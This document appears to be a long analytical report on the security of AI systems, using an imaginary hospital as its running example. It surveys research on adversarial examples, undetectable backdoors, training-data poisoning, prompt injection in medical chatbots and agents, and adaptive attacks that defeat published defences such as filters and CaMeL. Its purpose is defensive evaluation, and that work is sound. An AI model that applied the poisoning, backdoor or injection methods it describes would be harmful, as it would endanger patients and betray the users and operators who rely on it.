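If every possible classifier had adversarial examples, no regulator could sensibly require a medical device to have none. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* that, under certain conditions, every classifier does have them. They treat each image as a point in a cube with one dimension for every pixel value. A classifier divides the cube into regions, one per class. When the cube has many dimensions, a region that fills no more than half of it has nearly all of its volume close to its boundary, so a small change to almost any point in the region is enough to change its class.

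The theorem concerns any class whose region fills at most half of the cube. Take a random image from that class and allow a total change of at most *ε*, measured as straight-line distance in the cube. The classifier either gets the image wrong already or can be made to get it wrong with a probability of at least

1 − *U* · e^(−π*ε*²) / (2π*ε*)

This version includes a correction by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues to the published formula. *U* is the class's highest density anywhere in the cube. It equals 1 if the images are spread evenly over the whole cube and rises as they cluster more tightly. With *U* = 1 and *ε* = 1, the probability is at least 99.3%. For an image with 150,528 values, a total change of 1 is less than one brightness step per value. The proof covers every possible classifier.

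However, the argument depends heavily on *U*. Images spread evenly over the cube would look like television static. In real images, neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, and each class occupies a tiny part of the cube. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) raised this problem early on, pointing out that if natural images lie far from any boundary, the argument fails to explain why attackers can alter them so easily.

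Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues have since measured the clustering in photographs of seeds and food and in AI-generated pictures. For the seed photographs at 64 by 64 pixels, their average estimate implies a *U* of at least e to the power of 22,000. The formula's lower bound on the probability is then far below zero, which gives no information. The estimates are rough, because the team had to make dozens of altered copies of each picture to have enough data. But the measured exponents would have to be thousands of times too high for the theorem to be informative about these images.

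Tight clustering is necessary for a robust classifier to exist, but it doesn't make the images safe. The classes also have to be far enough apart, and nobody knows how to check this for real images. In the team's experiments with 192 trained networks, attacks consistently became easier as resolution increased. The researchers leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise concludes that geometry alone probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples.

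Shafahi and colleagues found evidence that classifiers are vulnerable to attack partly because of how they are trained. They enlarged images of handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that this leaves the best achievable robustness essentially unchanged if the permitted change to the image is scaled up to match. But a classifier trained in the ordinary way was far easier to fool on the enlarged digits. Training it on adversarial examples brought the results back into line with the theory.

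Better training may also have limits. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) proves that for some tasks a robust classifier exists and the data are sufficient to identify it, but no algorithm in a broad class can find it in a reasonable time. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that adversarial examples exist for a common image-analysis design with random parameters, and cites earlier proofs for trained networks with two layers. Neither kind of network closely resembles the classifier a hospital would buy.

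*Can We Rely on AI?* (2023) observes that avoiding any such result requires breaking one of its assumptions. One way is to let the classifier answer "don't know". An attacker could then make it answer "don't know" for urgent X-rays, which would cause delays but is better than labelling them normal.

Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable is "ill-posed", because the limit on robustness depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how changes to the input are measured. For the same reason, a rule that a device must have no adversarial examples would mean very little unless it also specified which changes count. The theorems don't show that a secure image classifier is impossible or that attacks on AI differ in kind from other attacks.

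### Instructions and data in one channel

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) once suggested that prompt injection might become the SQL injection of the future, according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argued that the comparison is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a similar fix.

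In an SQL injection, a visitor types text into a web form and the database runs it as a command. A program can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the database a fixed command with a placeholder and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database then treats that text as data, whatever it contains. These attacks peaked around 2010, and David C reports that they are now rare on websites.

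A language model has no equivalent of the gap. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, whether that text came from the developer or from a stranger's letter. Developers can mark the letter as data and train the model to give priority to their own instructions. These measures make an attack less likely to work, but they don't enforce a boundary between instructions and data. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. He calls these models "inherently confusable" deputies, meaning programs that an outsider can trick into misusing their privileges.

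Of the four arguments, this one shows the clearest difference in kind, because current language models have no counterpart to the control that solves the problem in databases. However, it depends on how today's models work and does not rule out a future design that keeps instructions and data apart.

David C nevertheless recommends conventional remedies. One is to give a model no more privileges than the person whose text it is reading. While the hospital's drafting model reads a letter from outside, it would be unable to open other patients' records or send messages. Ordinary program code would enforce this limit, so it would hold however the attacker worded the letter. He also recommends logging what the model does, since attackers usually need several attempts and the failed ones may expose them. He has little faith in filters for known phrases, because an attacker can reword the same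 instruction in endless ways.

Restricting privileges would not stop a malicious letter from making the model omit a finding from its draft, because writing the draft is the model's job. David C accepts that some risk will remain, and advises that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate that risk. A quality team therefore has to test the model and also check what the surrounding system allows it to do, and whether the radiologist really compares the draft with the image.

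### Training data as a way in

An outsider who can't get into an AI vendor's network may still influence its product by publishing data that the vendor later collects. Ordinary software has a similar weakness, because companies build programs on free code written by strangers, and attackers sometimes hide malicious code in it. Many precautions apply to both, such as recording where each component came from, limiting who can contribute, and checking that files have not changed since someone approved them.

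Poisoned data therefore enters by a familiar route, but it is harder to inspect than code. A reviewer can read suspicious code and work out what it does. A single poisoned X-ray may look unremarkable, because its effect appears only after training combines it with thousands of others. Reviewers could then examine the finished model, but there are theoretical limits to what that can achieve.

### Backdoors that tests cannot find

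In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider an attacker who trains a model for somebody else. Their example is a bank that hires a company to build a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but secretly keeps a way to get any application approved by changing a few digits of the requested amount. The bank tests the classifier on a sample of real applications and doesn't detect the backdoor, because the sample is extremely unlikely to include an application with the digits that trigger approval.

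In one version of the attack, the company adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The classifier treats part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the hidden check sets the answer. Otherwise the classifier works normally. Without the key, no efficient program can find any application on which the altered classifier and the original disagree. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, an assumption that most of modern cryptography also relies on.

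The method described by Goldwasser and colleagues can hide a signature check in any model, so passing tests of inputs and outputs, however many, is no evidence that a dishonest supplier has not used it. But a programmer could hide the same check in ordinary software, and such tests would miss it there too. Both cases require inspecting the model or software itself, and Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone who inspects the model.

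Another of their constructions also defeats that inspection. It applies to a simple type of network in which one layer of parameters is random and only the final layer is trained. The supplier uses the agreed algorithm and data but draws the random numbers from a rigged source. A buyer who has every parameter and all the training data still cannot distinguish the resulting model from one built with properly drawn random numbers without solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

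Conventional software has at most a distant parallel to an attack hidden in a trained model's parameters: a constant in an encryption program that looks random but gives whoever chose it a secret advantage. An encryption program has few such constants, and its designers can explain how they chose them, whereas a trained model consists almost entirely of numbers that nobody can explain individually. This is the strongest theoretical reason to think that inspecting a model differs in kind from inspecting code.

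The proof covers only networks with a single hidden layer, while the models in a hospital would have many layers and go through extensive training after their random start. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor would survive that training. Anyone who obtained an altered input and its original could also recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

Outsiders who can only contribute training data appear to be in a weaker position. The preprint *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers whose secret rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples. The model has to learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the model,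 and the backdoor doesn't work. In experiments on four language models, the attacker and the defender either both succeeded or both failed, as this argument predicts.

The defender in Kaneko's proof needs access to the model's parameters and a representative set of inputs that contain the trigger. A hospital that has never noticed an attack has no such set, and the proof doesn't show how to get one. It also doesn't cover attackers who edit the parameters, rig the random numbers or design the poisoned inputs around a secret key. But it suggests that the worst theoretical case involves a dishonest supplier rather than a stranger who uploads poisoned images.

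Goldwasser and colleagues discuss two protections that don't depend on finding the backdoor. The buyer can add random noise to each input and average the model's answers. This cancels the effect of small changes an attacker makes to the input, but only if the buyer knows roughly how large those changes can be. Alternatively, the supplier can prove mathematically that it followed the agreed training procedure, using random numbers that the buyer provided or can verify. This proof suits a buyer who knows exactly how to train the model and only needs to rent computing power. It is much harder to apply when the buyer is also paying for the supplier's expertise, as hospitals usually are when they buy a finished diagnostic system.

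## Experiments on image classifiers and detection systems

Researchers can use experiments to measure how easily an attacker could fool a particular product, which theory does not establish, but the results apply to the products and conditions they choose. Most experiments test a model by itself, while a real product also relies on rules, other sensors and people who may notice a mistake.

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples for neural networks in 2013, and a year later Goodfellow and colleagues published a fast way to compute them, which researchers still use. The early attacks altered image files rather than physical objects. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, a car's sign recognition.

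### Malware in Gmail attachments

Gmail scans attachments for malware, software written to harm or misuse a computer. Thorough scanning is slow, so Gmail has specialised scanners for different types of file. Magika, a model Google has published, helps decide which scanner gets each file. If Magika misclassifies a malicious PDF as another type of file, the PDF may go to a scanner that isn't designed to find malware in PDFs.

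Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, tested this weakness with the Gmail team's permission. They used 1,130 files, ten for each of the 113 file types that Magika recognised. They had white-box access, as anyone could, because Gmail was running the version that Google had published. Magika examines only 1,536 bytes of a file, however long it is. Changing five of those bytes made it misclassify 90% of the files, though many of the altered files might no longer have opened. The researchers then tested seven common formats, making only changes that kept the files working. Changing 13 bytes produced a 90% success rate in every format, and with no limit on the number of changes the attack always succeeded.

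These percentages count misclassified files, not delivered malware. The team reports a single proof of concept against Gmail as a whole, and it required more than fooling Magika. Gmail blocks some files because of their extension (the ending of the file name) and appears to send anything ending in .pdf to the PDF scanner regardless of how Magika would classify it, so the researchers had to remove the extension. They also had to start with malware that popular antivirus programs didn't recognise. Gmail then delivered the file to a second account they controlled. The recipient would still have to open a file with no extension, which worked on one version of Linux but might require some persuasion on other systems.

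A simple rule about file names blocked the most direct version of the attack. One attack still succeeded, so the rule wasn't enough, but a single success can't be used to estimate the success rate across Gmail.

The team next tried to protect a private version of the model by retraining Magika so that its parameters differed from the published ones. This cut the success rate of attacks that changed ten bytes from about 90% to 35%. But an attacker could recover most of that loss by training several substitute models and finding changes that fooled all of them. The researchers also tried adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% when the examples had up to ten changed bytes, and below 90% when they had up to 15. Errors on that scale would affect a very large number of Gmail users.

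The most effective defence scrambles each input with a secret key before the model processes it. An attacker who knew the method but not the key trained 512 substitute models and needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google has deployed this defence in Gmail.

The defence has limits that Nasr and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker who stole the key or could test a very large number of files on the real system would do better. A malware author also isn't limited to 50 bytes, since the altered file only has to work, not look unchanged to a person. The number of bytes is a rough measure of difficulty, useful mainly for comparing defences.

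### Stickers on traffic signs

Several research teams had kept image-recognition models from detecting traffic signs by putting specially designed stickers on the signs. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether three of these attacks work on commercially available cars. They borrowed or rented four car models from popular brands and drove them past stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs on the roof of a parking structure. The team had only black-box access to the cars, so it designed the stickers using two public image-recognition models, hoping they would also fool the cars.

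Not every car recognises both kinds of sign, which left five pairings of car and sign. With three attacks and two public models, this made 30 combinations. The researchers tried each one three times.

Two of the 30 combinations worked, both on the stop sign with the same car, and they worked every time. None of the 18 combinations with speed-limit signs worked. The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks on models other than the ones they were designed for. The 6.7% does not describe the risk to any one car, because it averages the vulnerable car with three that resisted every attack the team tried.

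Wang and colleagues suspect that the cars' memory is a major reason for the low rate. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after detecting it for a second and didn't drop it until they had driven past its position, even when the researchers had taken it away a minute earlier. Stickers meant to hide a sign from such a car therefore have to work at every moment when the car could recognise it, while an attack meant to make the car detect a sign that isn't there has to succeed only once.

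Suppose a car has *m* separate chances to recognise a sign, and an attack succeeds on each of them with probability *x*. The probabilities for the whole approach are then:

- hiding a real sign: *x*^*m*
- making a false sign appear: 1 − (1 − *x*)^*m*

With *x* = 0.5 and *m* = 5, the first is about 3% and the second about 97%. Averaging the results for individual video frames would give 50% for both.

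The team used a version of this calculation to reassess the three hiding attacks with white-box access, this time on public models rather than cars. Their average success rates of 57%, 87% and 48% fell to 7%, 45% and 5%. One of the earlier papers also included an attack that makes a false stop sign appear. On individual frames, it was about a third as successful as that paper's hiding attack. With memory included, it succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 45% for the hiding attack. The researchers did not test false signs on the four cars, so they may have left out the more dangerous attack.

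However, memory can't fully explain the results on real cars. The stickers fooled only one car, which was among those that remembered signs, and all six attacks failed on the car that showed no such memory.

The slow tests may also understate how well hiding attacks would work on the road. The cars drove at 5 mph, the limit on the roof, and at that speed they need about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres before a sign. At 30 mph they would need just over two. If stickers have a 90% chance of working in any given second, the formula implies that they would hide the sign for the whole of a slow approach about 24% of the time, and a fast one about 79% of the time. However, the formula treats each second as independent, which is doubtful because every combination either worked all three times or failed all three times.

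The attack counted as a success if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. This failure alone is unlikely to cause a crash, because an attentive driver can still see a stop sign with stickers on it. The risk would be greater in a car that responds to signs automatically. A map could in principle supply the missing sign, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the brands they tested use anything except the camera for this function. They reported their results to the manufacturers and did not test any defences.

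### Medical images

Dietrich and McShannon (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound*, trained a model to outline nodules (lumps) in the thyroid gland. They then attacked it with black-box access, in which the attacker could submit 500 altered versions of each image and see the outline the model drew for each version. The test covered 31 images, one per nodule.

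The researchers measured success by the Dice score, which is twice the area that two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas. A score of 1 means the model's outline matches the radiologist's exactly, and 0 means they don't overlap. Without an attack, the model averaged 0.76. One attack exaggerated the natural graininess of ultrasound near the edge of the nodule and reduced the average to 0.47, although the drop on individual images ranged from 0.04 to 0.78. Another altered the texture of the image and reduced the average to 0.65. A general-purpose attack with the same number of queries reduced it only to 0.75, which suggests that knowing how ultrasound images work gives an attacker a large advantage.

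Smoothing the images before analysis raised the score under the graininess attack from 0.47 to 0.57 and barely lowered the score on unaltered images. Two other defences did slightly less well. None of the three produced a statistically significant improvement against the texture attack, but 31 images are too few to detect a small benefit.

The attacker in this experiment could compare each attempt with the radiologist's correct outline, an advantage a real attacker would rarely have. The defences also had an advantage because the attacks were not adaptive, so the score of 0.57 may be better than they would achieve against an attacker who knew about the defences.

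It is also unclear how large the effect would be in a clinic. Ultrasound produces moving images, but Dietrich and McShannon altered only one frame from each clip. If a false outline jumped from frame to frame, it might reveal the attack. The researchers didn't ask radiologists whether they could spot the altered images, or test whether the wrong outlines would change anyone's treatment.

Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) included a clinician in their study, *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*. With white-box access to chest X-ray classifiers, they used an image generator to redraw each X-ray so that the classifier would misclassify it. They measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen image with a disease a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. For three classifiers that detect 15 diseases, AUROC fell from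 0.78–0.83 to 0.44–0.49.

The clinician's reading stayed the same for 73.8% of the altered images in the test with 15 diseases, and for 95.9% in a test with only one. The attack therefore changed the clinician's reading too in about a quarter of the multi-disease images, and it would be wrong to blame the classifier alone for those. The main comparison also does not include X-rays that the generator redrew without attacking the classifier, so the redrawing itself may account for some of the lost accuracy. Pal and colleagues call the clinician's assessment initial and want more radiologists to repeat it.

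Even so, the result helps show where human review would protect the imaginary hospital. A radiologist who looked at an altered X-ray would usually still see the disease and could correct a wrong draft report, but couldn't undo the delay caused by a wrong place in the queue. The experiment didn't measure whether radiologists would stick to their own reading when it differed from the AI's.

### Network intrusion detection

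A network intrusion detection system monitors network traffic for signs of an attack. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) tested about 2,200 neural network configurations for this task on a public data set. The attacker had white-box access and tried to make malicious traffic pass as harmless. The attacks were gradient-based, meaning they calculated how the model's error responds to each input and changed the inputs accordingly.

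Smaller networks were harder to fool. Under a strong attack, a network with one hidden layer, 30 inputs and no defence failed less than 30% of the time, while deeper networks with all 123 inputs failed more than half the time despite adversarial training. The small network also detected unaltered malicious traffic almost perfectly and took less time to train.

Part of this apparent protection may be an illusion. The small network uses a common type of unit that outputs zero for any negative input. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute the advantage of these units to gradient masking. Where the output is zero, the gradient is also zero and doesn't show which way to change the input. The experiment included only attacks that follow the model's own gradient, so the weakness may still be there for an attacker who finds it by other means, such as practising on a substitute model as Nasr and colleagues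 did.

elShehaby and Matrawy doubt that gradient-based attacks are practical against real intrusion detection. Outsiders can't normally see the model's parameters, and these systems don't answer queries from strangers. The inputs are also closely related to one another. They are numbers that summarise traffic, and an attacker who sends more packets, for example, will usually change the total amount of data and the length of the connection as well. In the experiment, the attacker could change the numbers directly. A real intruder would have to produce traffic that has those numbers and still does its damage. The researchers think that simple, blind changes to the traffic are a more realistic threat, because they require no knowledge of the model.

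If elShehaby and Matrawy are right, their success rates are a poor measure of security in practice. Gradient masking hinders attackers who use gradients, and they consider such attackers unlikely. They did not test how blind changes affect the small network. A company might still prefer that network because it is cheap and accurate, but it shouldn't treat a low success rate in these tests as proof that the network resists intruders.

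### Where defences stand

Researchers have worked on defences for more than ten years, and according to Nasr and colleagues, none has entirely removed the weakness. Adversarial training is still the standard method. In the X-ray experiment by Pal and colleagues, it raised one attacked classifier's AUROC from 0.44 to 0.54, compared with 0.80 on unaltered images. Blurring the images raised the AUROC to 0.46, and compressing them raised it to 0.465.

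Some recent claims are much stronger. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports "unusually high detection rates" for white-box attacks on radiology models. The method disturbs each image slightly and checks how the model's predictions change, so a vendor could add it to an existing product without retraining. The paper concludes that medical systems could rely on neural networks "without fear" of falsified images, partly because its researchers could not craft an adaptive attack. That is weak support for such a broad claim, since they may not have found the right attack. Outside researchers would have to try to break the defence before a hospital could rely on it.

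The work on Gmail had the more modest aim of stopping Magika from being the easiest part of the system to attack. A quality team can test against that standard, and the defence met it for attackers without the key. It is uncertain whether the defence would help in medicine. Nasr and colleagues suspect that scrambling works on files because different file types have very different patterns, and they warn that it could make a model much less useful where the patterns are subtler. Early signs of disease on an X-ray are likely to be subtle in this way.

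### From a fooled model to harm

An attack success rate describes attempts that researchers made on inputs they selected, and it is a limited measure even of the model. Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, tested two families of image classifier on four medical data sets and concluded that the rate alone is an inadequate indicator of robustness. They want evaluations to also consider how an attack works and what resources it needs.

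Besides the model itself, the rate of harm depends on how often people attack the system, how many altered inputs reach the model, whether anyone catches the resulting errors, and how often an uncaught error injures someone. Suppose an attacker alters 100 X-rays in the imaginary hospital, and a routine file check rejects 10 of them. The classifier misjudges 72 of the remaining 90, so the attack success rate is 80%. Radiologists happen to read 60 of those 72 in time anyway. Of the 12 patients whose diagnosis comes late, three suffer harm, which is 3% of the attacker's attempts. If nobody attacked the hospital, no patient would be harmed this way, but the attack success rate in a laboratory test of the same classifier would still be 80%.

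An attack can also be more likely to succeed against a system than against its model alone. The 20% success rate against Gmail's improved defence applies to one file. If an attacker sends ten different files, each with an independent 20% chance, the probability that Gmail misclassifies at least one is about 89%. A car's memory can similarly make an attack with false signs more likely to succeed. An assessor therefore can't account for the rest of the product by reducing a laboratory result by a standard amount. The only reliable way to assess the attack is to test it on the complete product, as Wang and colleagues did, or at least to work out how each additional safeguard would affect it.

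A successful experiment proves that an attack is possible under the test conditions, which is enough reason to act. If a car misses a stop sign three times out of three, its manufacturer has a fault to investigate, whether or not any criminal knows about it. A failed experiment proves less, because a better attack might have worked.

These experiments cannot show how often people will attempt such attacks. The researchers chose their targets for scientific reasons, and they had expertise, time and, in the Gmail experiment, the owner's permission. A criminal who wants to deliver malware has no reason to prefer an adversarial example to a stolen password. Nasr and colleagues report that the usual explanation for the small number of known gradient-based attacks on real products is that there is nearly always an easier way to get the same result.

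## Experiments on language models and AI agents

An attack on a language model can be ordinary prose, so more people can attempt one than can attack an image classifier. Fooling a classifier usually takes software that can compute the right change to an image. An attacker can put the text in a language model's training data, where it changes the model, or in something the trained model reads. Researchers have run controlled experiments on both methods.

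### How many documents it takes to poison a model

Earlier experiments on poisoning language models assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. If attacks needed a fixed percentage, large models would be hard to poison, because developers train them on more text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

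Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The models normally got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so larger models got more text. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which paired a trigger phrase with meaningless text so that the model would learn to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

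The researchers measured the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the text each model wrote with and without the trigger. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text was then noticeably worse. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

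A developer therefore can't rely on a large training set to dilute poisoned data. As the set grows, the attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents and has more places to put them.

The team also tested a different backdoor, which made an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. When the researchers continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the backdoor slowly weakened. How fast it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples, but they compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule.

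Fine-tuning is closer to what the imaginary hospital's vendor does when it retrains on radiologists' corrections. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with public parameters, to refuse harmful requests unless they included a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. Without the trigger, the model behaved normally, and it scored about as well on standard language tests as a model fine-tuned on clean data. The team got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

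These experiments do not show that 250 web pages would be enough to compromise a commercial product. The researchers put the poison directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get it past any filters the developer uses. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant, and they call earlier findings on that question inconclusive. Gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach. Nobody has established whether a backdoor that left collapsed lungs out of reports from one clinic would need many more documents.

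Souly and colleagues point out that defenders have one advantage against poisoning, because the attacker has to act first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. This helps only if somebody does the inspecting, and a hospital that buys a finished model usually has no access to the data.

### False medical information

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in early 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training dataset and produced models that could endanger patients, according to AHRQ PSNet's summary, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). The later overview *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* puts the misinformation at 0.001% of the data. Harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

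That share is about six times what was enough for Souly and colleagues' largest model. The two can't be compared directly, because one attack taught a model a single reaction to a rare phrase and the other was meant to corrupt what models wrote about medicine. The 4.8% rise is also modest. The unchanged benchmark scores matter more for quality assurance, since a hospital comparing models by those scores would have had no reason to reject the poisoned one.

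Alber and colleagues also built a filter that checks a model's answers against biomedical knowledge graphs, which are databases of established relationships, such as those between drugs and diseases. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of its alarms were correct. At those rates, for every 100 harmful answers, the filter would miss about eight and raise about 21 false alarms.

Such a filter would work better for a chatbot that answers medical questions than for the hospital's drafting model. A database of medical facts can show that a drug is wrong for a disease, but detecting that a report has left out a collapsed lung requires the patient's X-ray.

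### Injected instructions in medical conversations

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) tested whether injected text could make commercial models recommend dangerous treatments. The treatments in their 12 scenarios ranged from red ginseng for diabetes to thalidomide for nausea in pregnancy, when the drug can cause severe birth defects. Each scripted conversation had six turns. At the third, the researchers' software added instructions to the patient's message, some tailored to the patient's situation and others backed by invented studies or guidelines. An attack succeeded if the model made the unsafe recommendation at the fourth turn.

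The main experiment used three small, inexpensive models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. The attack succeeded in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%). Without an injection, the models gave comparable advice in only four of 108 conversations. The attack succeeded every time against GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, but failed in six of the 36 conversations with Claude 3 Haiku. At the sixth turn, after the patient had asked about safety, 75 of the 108 conversations still contained the manipulated advice.

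In October 2025 the team tried a refined version of the thalidomide attack on three flagship models. It worked five times out of five on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and four out of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Five runs per model are too few for a precise estimate, since an attack that works only 60% of the time would still succeed in all five runs about 8% of the time. But the results are enough to show that choosing a larger model did not remove the problem.

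The study assumed an attacker with a lot of control. For the flagship models, Lee and colleagues simulated malicious code in the patient's browser, such as a compromised extension, that changed messages before they reached the model. An attacker who can do that could probably also change the answer on the patient's screen without manipulating the model. The injected text also arrived as part of the user's own message, which a model is supposed to follow. A referral letter comes from a third party, and developers train models to be less likely to follow instructions in such text, so the 94.4% figure is a poor estimate of the danger from letters.

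The experiment also did not include a clinician. A radiologist checking a draft against the image might reject the draft, while a patient alone with a chatbot may have no way to tell that a guideline is fake. In a hospital, the injection could also arrive in the image itself. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* describes instructions hidden in pictures and in metadata, the descriptive information stored with a file.

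### Published defences against attackers who adapt

By 2025 researchers had published many defences against prompt injection, often reporting attack success rates close to zero. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, suspected that the tests were too easy, because most used a fixed list of known attacks that were not designed for the defence being tested. They therefore designed attacks specifically for each of 12 defences. Most of these defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get round a model's restrictions.

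In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly wrote a batch of texts, tried them on the defended system, scored the results and used the best texts to write the next batch. The team also held an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to beat some of the defences by hand. Attack success exceeded 90% for most of the 12 defences.

Two of the defences change the prompt. One marks which text is trustworthy, and the other repeats the user's request after any outside text. In AgentDojo, a simulated office where an agent handles tasks such as email and payments, they had held the success rate of standard attacks to as little as 1%. The adaptive attack raised the rate above 95% for both. It also raised the rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, from 2% to 96%.

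Filters, which are separate models that screen text for injections, did little better. Three of the four let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. Many of the successful attacks looked like routine office messages, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked legitimate mail.

A defence called MELON runs the agent twice, the second time without the user's real request, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action both times. Attackers beat it 76% of the time when they knew nothing about it and 95% of the time when they knew how it worked, so keeping the design secret would have helped only a little.

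These percentages can't be used to rank the defences because each defence had its own test. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and the program attacking the filters could see their confidence scores, which an outsider normally can't. The researchers wanted to know whether the defences could be beaten, not how much effort it would take, and they still consider filters useful against unskilled attackers.

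On a selected set of tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded on every task, although a task counted as a success if just one of the hundreds of participants succeeded. With images, by contrast, simple programs find adversarial examples much more efficiently than people do. A quality team that relied only on an automated attack tool would miss attacks that a skilled person might find.

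Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a weaker and more realistic attacker in *AutoDojo*. This attacker could plant text where an agent would read it, could see only how often the attack worked, and had six rounds to improve it with suggestions from another language model. On an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, the PIGuard filter had stopped all the standard attacks. The improved attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time, compared with 52.4% when there was no defence. The filter therefore prevented nearly half the attacks that would otherwise have worked, but a buyer looking at the standard test would have seen none succeed. The filter also reduced the number of legitimate tasks the agent completed by a quarter to a half, depending on the model.

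Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded more often when the user's request was vague. When the user told an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent to do whatever a document said, such as completing a to-do list, the standard attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time. For two more precise kinds of request, the rates were 63.9% and 43.3%. An injected instruction is hard to distinguish from a legitimate one if the user has asked the agent to take instructions from the document. A hospital could reduce this risk without new technology by giving the model narrow tasks.

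### CaMeL and the price of restriction

All the defences described so far try to make a model recognise or ignore malicious text. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL, which limits the consequences when a model is fooled, as they assume it sometimes will be. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that CaMeL separates the trusted sequence of actions from untrusted data. This separation is meant to compensate for the missing boundary between instructions and data inside the model.

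Suppose a radiologist asks an agent to find the referring doctor's address in a letter and send that doctor the finished report. The steps are roughly these:

1. A model that sees only the radiologist's request writes a short program: read the letter, extract the address, send the report.
2. A second, isolated model reads the letter and returns the address. It can't take any actions.
3. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the steps and keeps a record of where each piece of data came from.
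4. Before each action, the interpreter checks that record against a security policy. The policy might allow reports to go only to addresses in the hospital's own directory.

An instruction in the letter to delete files would have no effect, because deleting files is not in the program. The letter could still supply a false address, so the fourth step is necessary. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes this step as a check based on where data came from and the context of the action. The same paper criticises the interpreter for using a reduced version of the programming language Python, whose flexible features make it difficult to prove strong guarantees about where information flows.

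In the tests by Ma and colleagues, CaMeL was the most effective of ten defences overall. Standard attacks succeeded against it less than 10% of the time, and rewording an injection doesn't get past it as long as its policies are correct. But on four of the five models, it also reduced the number of completed tasks more than any other defence. PIGuard, another of the defences, cut completed tasks by at least a quarter on every model, so CaMeL must have cut them by at least that much on those four. A loss that large makes even a secure agent hard to recommend to a busy department.

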